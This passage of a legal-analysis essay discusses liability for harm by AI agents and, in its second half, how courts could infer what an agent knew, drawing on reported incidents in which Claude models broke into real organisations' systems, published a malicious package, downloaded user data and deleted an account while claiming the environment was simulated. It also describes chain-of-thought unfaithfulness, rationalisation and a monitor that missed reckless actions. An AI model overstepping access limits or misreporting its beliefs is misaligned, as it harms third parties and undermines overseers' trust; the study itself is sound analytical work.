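The most practical argument is that victims lack the evidence to prove fault. Penrow Glazing has never seen the model's training data or test results, and does not know which safeguards the developer considered and rejected. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, has drafted a model bill on strict liability. The institute argues that victims cannot realistically prove negligence, or even a defect, while a few developers hold all the evidence.

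Fault can be easier to prove in simple accidents. The law professor Anat Lior points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without seeing the car's data. But courts draw such inferences only when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness, and nobody can yet say that about most of the mistakes AI agents make.

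The developer is also best able to prevent errors and to spread the cost of those it can't prevent. Suppose again that its agents wrongly delete a hundred owners' files in a year, out of a million deletions, and that the average loss is $20,000, or $2 million in total. If the developer had to compensate the owners, it could add $2 to the price of each deletion or pay an insurer a similar amount. The owners could not protect themselves so cheaply, since most have never heard of the agent.

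A developer that has to pay for every wrong deletion has a reason to make improvements even if no court knows about them. Suppose its engineers could halve the error rate for $600,000 a year. Under a negligence rule, the developer risks little by not making the improvement if claimants' experts are unlikely to think of it. Under strict liability, the improvement would save the developer $1 million a year in compensation. Strict liability also removes the need to decide what reasonable care in training a model involves.

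Liability without proof of fault also gives a company less reason to avoid investigating its AI system's risks, because it has to pay for harm either way and so loses nothing by looking. The incentive not to look can survive under negligence rules, as one commenter on the online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out.

The last argument is about fairness. An order to pay compensation need not imply that anyone behaved badly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's revised law on defective products, states in its preamble that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

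### Dangerous activities, defective products and employees

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which can injure people even when everyone is careful. The Restatement requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm, and excludes activities in common use. Owners of wild animals are liable under a similar rule. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the law professor Gabriel Weil puts developing the most advanced AI in the same class as keeping wild animals.

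Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies the idea to a break-in in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than stolen data or financial loss. Penrow Glazing would probably lose under the doctrine, because deleting old bookkeeping records is a common activity that puts nobody in physical danger.

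Product liability is narrower in one way, because a manufacturer pays only if the product was defective. Penrow Glazing would sue the developer and would have to show that an agent is defective if it deletes a folder without checking who owns it.

Vicarious liability makes employers answer for wrongs that their employees commit at work, however carefully the employers chose and supervised them. The bookkeeping firm would have to pay if a court treated the agent as its employee and found that a human clerk who did the same thing would have been negligent.

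*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* extends the comparison with employees to criminal law. Whoever deploys an AI system would answer for its acts as if they were the deployer's own, and where an offence requires intent, the court would look for that intent in the AI system. This is "no-fault" only for the deployer, because a prosecutor would still face the difficulty of proving what the AI system knew or intended. Another commenter objects that someone whose dog bites a neighbour should pay the medical bills, but that it would be absurd to treat the owner as the biter. This is a good objection to criminal liability, but it doesn't apply to civil liability.

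Strict liability has attracted more support since the attacks, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by US senators of both parties to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Most of these proposals would not help Penrow Glazing. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for instance, applies only when the most powerful systems cause a catastrophe.

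### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union already has a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for some harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from that day. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date for coverage, which was one day later in the original text.

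A 1985 directive still governs older products, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Developers often update their AI systems, so this could happen quickly.

Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August 2026, and twelve other states had draft legislation, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so victims in a late country may have to rely on its older law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

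The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. Information is not a product, which may lead to disputes over whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is defective software or bad information. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand does too.

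Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for work.

Penrow Glazing would therefore get nothing under the directive, however defective the agent was, because it is a company and the records were for its business. If the folder had instead belonged to Ruth Penrow, a private client who kept the only copies of her family papers in it, she could claim the cost of restoring them. National law would determine whether she could also claim for distress.

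She would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it was less safe than the public has a right to expect. Judges would consider how the developer presented the agent, how people could be expected to use and misuse it, and whether it could keep learning after release. A warning would not make an unsafe agent safe. The developer also could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had programmed the deletion. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

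But a mistake by the agent does not prove that it is defective. If it deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 times and careful human clerks do so once in 1,000, a court might decide that the public has no right to expect better. Ruth Penrow would then bear her own loss, as she would under a negligence rule if everyone had taken care.

### Proof when nobody can explain the system

The claimant initially bears the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once Ruth Penrow has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present evidence, such as several million lines of logs, in a form that is easy to understand.

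The European Union's legislators added several presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
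| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult matters most for opaque systems. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify the presumption, and says that claimants need not explain the AI system's characteristics or how these make proof harder. Claimants still have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, but this is easier than meeting the high degree of probability that many European courts normally require.

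Ruth Penrow's expert could rerun the agent on folders with similar names. If it repeatedly chose the wrong one, she would have good evidence of a defect without anyone reading the model's weights. The developer would then have to prove that the agent was safe enough. Uncertainty about the product's safety would count against the developer, just as uncertainty about a defendant's sanity counts against the defendant under the presumption of sanity in a M'Naghten case.

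### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) contrasts it with the proposed product rules, which were based on strict liability. The directive still required fault but made it easier for victims to prove their case. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed the causal link. That could have helped Penrow Glazing, since companies can bring ordinary fault-based claims.

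The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act, the EU's main safety rules for AI, was enough. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has taken the same view.

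The AI Act lets regulators fine developers, but a fine does not compensate a victim. The product rules also have a gap relevant to recent attacks. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the rules may not cover an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a laboratory test. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

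### How knowledge comes back

Even under the revised directive, the undiscoverable-risk defence lets a developer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. Judges consider the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer that failed to look cannot rely on its own ignorance. A developer that can still update its model also has to keep up with new research.

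For an opaque system, much depends on what counts as discovering a defect. Nobody may be able to find the cause of the confusion over names in the weights, but anyone can observe the confusion by testing. The preamble refers to discovering that a defect exists, which suggests that observing it is enough. If the agent errs once in 10,000 deletions, the chance of seeing at least one error in 30,000 test deletions is

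1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95 per cent.

Automated tests on that scale are easy to run, so the defence should fail. It would be more plausible if the error happened only once in ten billion deletions, or only in circumstances no researcher had thought of.

Member states can depart from the defence. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Where the defence survives, the court has to decide what someone could have known, which is close to constructive knowledge. The main difference from negligence is that the developer has to prove its case and is held to a much higher standard than what a reasonable company would know.

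Duties to warn raise a similar issue in American product law, where a missing warning can itself be a defect. In a 1991 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court allowed Owens-Corning to argue that the risk was neither known nor knowable when it sold the product. Many states also require sellers to warn customers about some dangers discovered after the sale. If the developer's testers discovered the confusion over names a month after release, a court might need to establish who learned of it and when.

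Punitive damages depend even more directly on a person's state of mind. A claimant in California must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Evidence of what Ford knew about the Pinto led jurors in one case to award $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

Legislation can also make liability depend on the developer's state of mind again. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers of the largest models from claims over certain disasters, such as the death of 100 people. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Victims of the worst accidents would then have to argue about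 what the developer knew, though victims of smaller ones might not.

### Objections and replies

Strict liability may discourage useful products, because a developer pays for all the harm its agents do but receives only part of the benefit, while customers and the public get the rest. Kahn warns that it could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Someone who gives a model away has no sales revenue to pay damages with, and a developer that must pay for bookkeepers' mistakes may prefer to sell bookkeeping itself.

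Supporters can reply that victims already pay most of these costs. If an agent is not worth using at a price that includes the harm it does, it probably should not be on sale. That reply works well for lost files but less well for medical research, where withdrawing a product could lead to deaths. Legislators could limit strict liability to the most dangerous uses, or cap it.

A catastrophe creates the opposite problem, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, and the threat of still larger damages would then add no deterrence. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would make more money available to victims. The directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable company is insolvent.

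Another objection is that strict liability treats bad luck and wrongdoing alike. A developer that tested its agent for months owes Ruth Penrow the same compensation as one that threw away its testers' reports. Her loss is the same in both cases, though, and the careless developer will usually have more victims to pay. Courts can also add punitive damages or criminal penalties for deliberate wrongdoing, but a company that settles every claim quickly may never have to reveal what its managers knew. Kim adds that describing AI as autonomous and unpredictable plays down how much control people have over it. Strict liability is easier to defend on the grounds that developers can prevent harm than on the grounds that nobody could have prevented it.

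Small deployers have the best reason to object to liability without proof of fault. If it applied to every deployer, a bookkeeping firm with six employees could go bankrupt over an error in a model it could not inspect or repair. The Future of Life Institute says large developers already use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies.

The directive avoids much of this by placing liability mainly on manufacturers, who cannot use a contract to limit what they owe a victim. A bookkeeping firm that only uses an agent is not liable under it. But Januschewsky, who builds software with an AI coding tool, points out that one-person businesses that sell software will now be liable in the same way as a kettle manufacturer. The directive gives these businesses only limited help, since a larger company that builds their software into its own product may agree not to reclaim the compensation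 from them but does not have to.

In Axios, Lior suggests that the leading developers should often bear primary responsibility, and that companies whose choices in hosting or deploying a model contributed to the harm should bear a share. Legislators could make the developer compensate the victim first and then let it recover part of the money from a deployer that had, for example, switched off a check on ownership. The victim would not have to wait while the two companies argued about who had been careless.

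## Evidence on whether a model knew what it was doing

A victim who sues under strict liability does not have to prove what an AI agent knew, but a court that applied the nature limb to an agent would have to determine what the agent knew. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the fullest attempt so far to do this for real attacks, and it gave two different answers within six weeks.

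### Anthropic's change of position

The first answer came on 30 July 2026, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, each of which required a model to attack a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left a connection open. Anthropic wrote that the models had therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

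Anthropic withdrew much of this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which adds a fourth incident. The company's researchers write that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude said it believed. They now think the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

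A court would treat this as a dispute about the nature limb. The models plainly registered which commands they were giving, but they may not have known the circumstances, in particular that the computers at the other end belonged to strangers. If a court followed the 1843 answer about delusions, it would judge a model as though the facts were as the model believed. That would excuse a model that sincerely took the internet for a simulation, since it believed it was only doing the exercise Anthropic had set, but not a model that knew or suspected the truth.

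The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Over almost 1,900 actions, the model published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

The researchers blame biased reasoning and recklessness. By recklessness they mean a willingness to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. Legal recklessness also requires awareness of an unjustified risk, so their use of the word does not settle the legal question. They used four methods that bear on whether the model was aware of such a risk.

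### Reading the chain of thought

The researchers relied mainly on the chain of thought. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the registry's defences against bots suggested it was on the real internet, in which case publishing the package there would be a real attack. It later concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, one reason was that it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. It also took the systems' date of 2026 as proof of staging, presumably because its training data ended earlier. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

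To measure the bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its chain of thought, the original clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and otherwise did not address whether it was real.

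The two figures are not perfectly comparable. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, and nobody asked the original. That explains little of the gap, because the original expressed a view on nearly three-quarters of its actions and almost always concluded that it was in a simulation. More importantly, the original, unlike the copies, had read an instruction saying there was no internet access. A person who had read it would also take a realistic website for a good imitation, at least for a while.

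So the 79 per cent is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, but it does not establish that the model recognised them during the attack, which recklessness would require.

Other research gives reasons for caution about any chain of thought. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint at the answer to a question, check that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason before answering mentioned the hint in less than 20 per cent of the cases where they relied on it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, treats faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A reliability figure from multiple-choice questions therefore may not hold for a cyberattack.

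A court might still trust some parts of the text more than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Mythos 5 probably needed its written plans to get through hundreds of steps, so those are likely to be accurate. It had less need to remark on whether the internet was real. In five places it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, although Anthropic notes that none of these steps was itself harmful.

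A confident chain of thought can also mislead the reader. Anthropic ran an AI monitor, designed to catch sabotage and very reckless behaviour, over the record of the attack, and it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Jurors who read long passages about a simulation might be misled in the same way.

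### Asking follow-up questions

For the second method, the researchers cut off the record at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected the model's answers. This is like interrupting a suspect during a crime, except that the questioner can return to the same point and reword the question.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to roughly 15 per cent by about action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400. Near the end of the attack it jumped back to about 40 per cent, just after the software had replaced the long record with a summary to save space. This changed the text the model was reading but nothing in the outside world.

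This timing matters because the M'Naghten test, like the mental element of most offences, concerns the accused's state of mind at the time of the act. Mythos 5 acknowledged the danger most readily when it made its plan and least readily when it carried the plan out. Courts have dealt with a similar gap in human cases. In *Thabo Meli v The Queen* (1954), a group of men struck their victim, intending to kill him, and then rolled what they thought was his corpse over a low cliff. He died of exposure at the bottom. They argued that they had not intended to kill when they did the act that caused his death, but the Privy Council treated the whole plan as one series of acts and upheld their murder convictions. A court could similarly treat the decision to publish and the publication as one course of conduct, so that a doubt the model had at the start would still count.

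The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That may be right, but offering privacy also implies that there is something to confess, and most of the private answers still denied any harm.

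When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it said instead that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7 per cent did it stop or reduce what it was doing. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, but when challenged it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. The researchers conclude that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of its beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief and produced each answer to suit the question.

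People also misreport their own reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The experimenters could detect the error because they had a separate record of the choice, but nobody has a separate record of what Mythos 5 believed.

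### Rerunning the attack with different evidence

Resampling avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on the model's account of itself. The researchers cut off the record just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, added details suggesting that the systems were real, and let the model continue. They repeated this many times and compared the results with reruns of the unedited record.

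The added evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model acted against the target in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without that evidence. In a further test, Mythos 5 read a single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. It then never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

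Evidence that weakened the model's belief in the simulation did not make the attack less common, which counts against the view that the attack depended only on a sincere belief in the simulation. The unambiguous line did make a difference, which suggests that the model was not wholly indifferent to real victims. The model behaved like a hunter who fires at a movement in the bushes unless he is certain that it is a person, which the criminal law would call reckless.

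However, the 88 per cent is the share of reruns in which the model mentioned the possibility, not how likely the model thought it was. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it answered yes in 17 per cent of the reruns with evidence of reality and 10 per cent of those without, which is too small a difference to rely on. The model was also continuing a long record of its own earlier commitments, which made it more likely to carry on as before. Even a reminder of the task's limits lost much of its effect within three turns.

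A more basic limitation is that resampling shows only what the model would have done if it had seen clearer evidence, and courts do not convict people for what they would have done. Someone who takes a stranger's coat by mistake is not a thief, even if he would have taken it knowing it wasn't his. So the experiment cannot by itself prove that Mythos 5 was aware of the risk in the original run, though it does weaken the claim that the model attacked only because it was mistaken.

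Anthropic also built new simulated tests with similar temptations and ran Mythos 5 through them 150 times. The model did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of the runs, and in every one of those it had concluded that the environment or the people in it were fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit in replications of a separate incident. Either believing this makes the model willing to do harm, or its drive to finish the task leads it to believe this. These tests cannot easily separate the two explanations, because the environments really were fake.

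Another, more innocent explanation for the bias is that many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. A person with the same experience might do the same. But in some of the training tasks, Mythos 5 also gave the simulation as a reason for guessing passwords or using a colleague's payment card. Even if it was reasonable to assume the environment was simulated, it would not be reasonable to risk a stranger's security on that assumption.

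### Looking inside the model

The fourth method was interpretability. The main tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two models that researchers train together. The first writes a paragraph of English describing the activations of the model under study, which are the numbers inside it at one moment. The second tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

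Anthropic applied this tool to the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19 per cent), the description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt about the simulation. A second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that normally precede a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more prominent when the model was describing the environment as simulated (11.6 per cent of positions, against 8.2 per cent in comparison passages). The researchers call these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own.

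That caution seems right. Four-fifths of the actions had no such signal. To interpret the rest, a court would need to know how often the same signal appears when a model really is in a simulation. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description referred to a real payment page loading, which might mean only that the page was not an error message.

Outside research gives some support to the method. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. They asked the model to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not report when asked. They also gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases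 in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions from these cases contained phrases such as "mock license records". This is close to the evidence a court would want, but scores on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use it to compare versions of the NLA.

The main objection is to how researchers train NLAs. As Šekrst and Geld argue, the reward depends on whether a description identifies the right activation, and a description can do that while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that reads, in effect, "this state occurs with words like *sorry*, and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The mention of *sorry* may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the claim about the model's decision could be false without affecting the reward.

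*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on this weakness. Using the explanations from 40 conversations, a monitoring model scored a true account of an activation against eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it scored higher in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing. Lek, Xia and colleagues found that standard training makes the explanations more useful for predicting what a model will do but also adds more unsupported detail (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026).

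Lawyers would probably be most tempted by NLA descriptions that seem to reveal a motive. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, the descriptions of about 4 per cent of the answers (103 of 2,430) showed repeated signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, and Anthropic accepts that the tool may only have described that text. Šekrst and Geld warn regulators against treating NLA descriptions as testimony, or the absence of a description as proof of innocence.

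It is also unclear how well these tools reveal causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with NLAs or two other tools for reading activations than with the written record alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, they included that causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The experiment used smaller models than Mythos 5, but a court would ask the same kind of question about Mythos 5.

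### Whether a representation is a belief

Even if an NLA correctly reported that something inside Mythos 5 represented the environment as real, that would not show that Mythos 5 believed it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that language models have internal representations of the kind that explain much human and animal behaviour. One of its examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which internally tracks the state of the board. But the paper leaves open whether such representations are beliefs or knowledge. Readers of a novel represent its events without believing they happened, and a model may have to represent the idea that the internet is real in order to reject it.

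Other researchers look for beliefs in patterns of behaviour, in line with the functional accounts discussed earlier. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, treats a model as having a belief when it answers several related questions consistently. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers ask a model many questions about each case and try to summarise its answers with a single number for the strength of its belief. If the model acts as though it has a belief, that number should predict its individual answers fairly well. The probabilities that models state are fairly good measures of belief in this sense, especially for the most capable models.

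By this standard, it is doubtful that Mythos 5 had one stable belief about the internet. It acknowledged effects on real systems in 88 per cent of its answers at one point and in almost none later, and it admitted harm twice as often in private. No single number could predict these differences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, suggests that a model may be "split-brained". It might have a belief at one point in its text and lack it at the next, or one part of its machinery might drive an action while another represents a negative judgment of that action. The nature limb assumes a single person who either knew or did not. If nothing in the model corresponds to that person, even perfect interpretability would not give a yes or no answer.

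### Ignorance, mistake, recklessness or wilful blindness

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a bad action as misalignment if the AI system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. This distinction helps engineers choose a remedy, but it has no category for a system that suspected it was violating the user's intent or causing harm and went ahead. Criminal law has categories for such cases, and three of the models in the Anthropic incidents fit them differently.

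Mythos 5 itself raised the possibility of a real attack, so it was not simply ignorant. Its final position was a mistake, at least in form. The law might treat that mistake as wilful blindness if the model had believed that the internet was very probably real and had deliberately avoided finding out. The model never tested this systematically, which is consistent with wilful blindness, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Recklessness is the closest match, particularly around the time the model made its plan, when it acknowledged the risk most readily.

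The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, put more effort into checking whether the internet was real. After its assigned target shut down, it spent a long stretch of reasoning on tests, and wrongly concluded that it had found a sealed replica. Some of the evidence pointed that way, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But the model took 31 per cent of the evidence as a sign that the internet was real, while a fresh copy that saw each piece separately took 66 per cent that way. The original model then broke into a stranger's system, and stopped much later, when it recognised a real company's name.

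The model's conduct looks more like a mistake than recklessness. In English law an honest mistake can rule out knowledge or recklessness even if it is unreasonable, so a human who had investigated and got the answer wrong would at most be negligent. It is not wilful blindness either, because the model tried to find out the truth. When the researchers explicitly allowed it to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone, which suggests that it had no particular wish to attack anyone.

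Some of the evidence is less favourable. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The NLA descriptions also consistently showed a sign of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the situation was real, it left the real targets alone but always looked for others that might be simulated. A court might therefore accept that the mistake was honest at first but doubt that it was still honest later in the run.

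Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When questioned during the attack, it said that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic then reran the attack with various additions to the record.

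| What the researchers added | Only read from the real system | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past its login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already accepted that. Evidence about permission did, so the model's assumption that it was authorised probably played a part in the attack. That assumption could matter in court, because the basic English hacking offence, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. A human who honestly believed what Opus 4.7 said it believed would not be guilty of that offence.

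The belief was not firm, though. When the researchers asked the model to divide its confidence between three descriptions of the target, it gave 25 per cent on average to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Attacking a company's live systems at those odds is recklessness, if the model was tracking that uncertainty at the time. It may not have been, because in reruns without such questions it mentioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5 per cent of the time. In that case negligence is the closer match, since there is no evidence that Opus 4.7 avoided the question for fear of the answer. When asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that it had none, but the question may have created a doubt that the model did not have during the attack.

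### What a court could safely infer

The most reliable findings concern what a model could recognise and what changed its behaviour. Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones when it saw the evidence piece by piece, and it stopped when given an unambiguous statement but not when given strong hints. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission. These findings come from comparing the same model under different conditions, and Anthropic has most confidence in such comparisons because AI graders classified most of the outputs. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort both sides of a comparison similarly.

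Claims about what a model believed at a particular moment would be much less safe. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An excuse should not be accepted solely because of a statement in the chain of thought, or rejected solely because of an NLA description.

Because the evidence is so uncertain, the result may depend on who has to prove what. If Mythos 5 were a human defendant pleading insanity, the defence would have trouble showing that it probably did not know it was attacking real systems. A prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did know would also fail. A prosecutor who had to prove only recklessness would have a better case, and could begin with what the model wrote when it first suspected it was on the real internet.

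A court would also have to consider who produced the evidence. Anthropic chose the questions, the edits and the points at which to rerun its own model, and its first explanation put most of the blame on a faulty set-up. It has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check the analysis, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. A victim's expert would need similar access. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, nobody can repeat an incident unless someone has kept the messages and files unchanged, and even then the agent may have used live services that have since changed.

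When the records survive, the experiments can be simple. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the name "max" for a number that was not the maximum. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2.

Penrow Glazing's expert could do the same with the bookkeeping agent. If the expert gave the folder a name quite unlike the client's and the agent stopped deleting it, the similar name had probably misled the agent. The expert could then restore the name and put a clear statement of ownership at the top of every file. If the agent now left the folder alone, the original deletion would look like a mistake about ownership. If it noted the other owner and deleted the folder anyway, what it originally wrote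 about ownership would be a much weaker excuse, although the court still could not be sure what the agent had registered when it first deleted the folder.

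## Acting against a stated judgment that the act is wrong

The oldest objection to the M'Naghten test is that it does not excuse people who know an act is wrong but cannot stop themselves. M'Naghten's doctors testified that he lost his self-control as well as his sense of right and wrong, but the judges' answers dealt only with knowledge. AI agents now raise a version of the same problem. A bookkeeping agent might tell anyone who asked that deleting Penrow Glazing's folder would be wrong, and then delete it.

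### Tests of self-control

Some American courts added a second test, the irresistible-impulse test, to cover loss of control. In *Parsons v. State* (1887), the Alabama Supreme Court held that a defendant who knew right from wrong should still be acquitted if a mental disease had destroyed his power to choose between them and was the sole cause of the crime.

The irresistible impulse defense is hard to prove because jurors have to distinguish an impulse the defendant could not resist from one he merely did not resist. In 1982 the American Psychiatric Association thought that line was about as sharp as the one between twilight and dusk. Lawyers have often tried to draw it by asking whether the defendant would have held back with a policeman beside him. If so, he could control himself. Taken strictly, this test excludes almost everyone from the defense, including people who struggle with a compulsion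 for weeks and could put it off for another hour.

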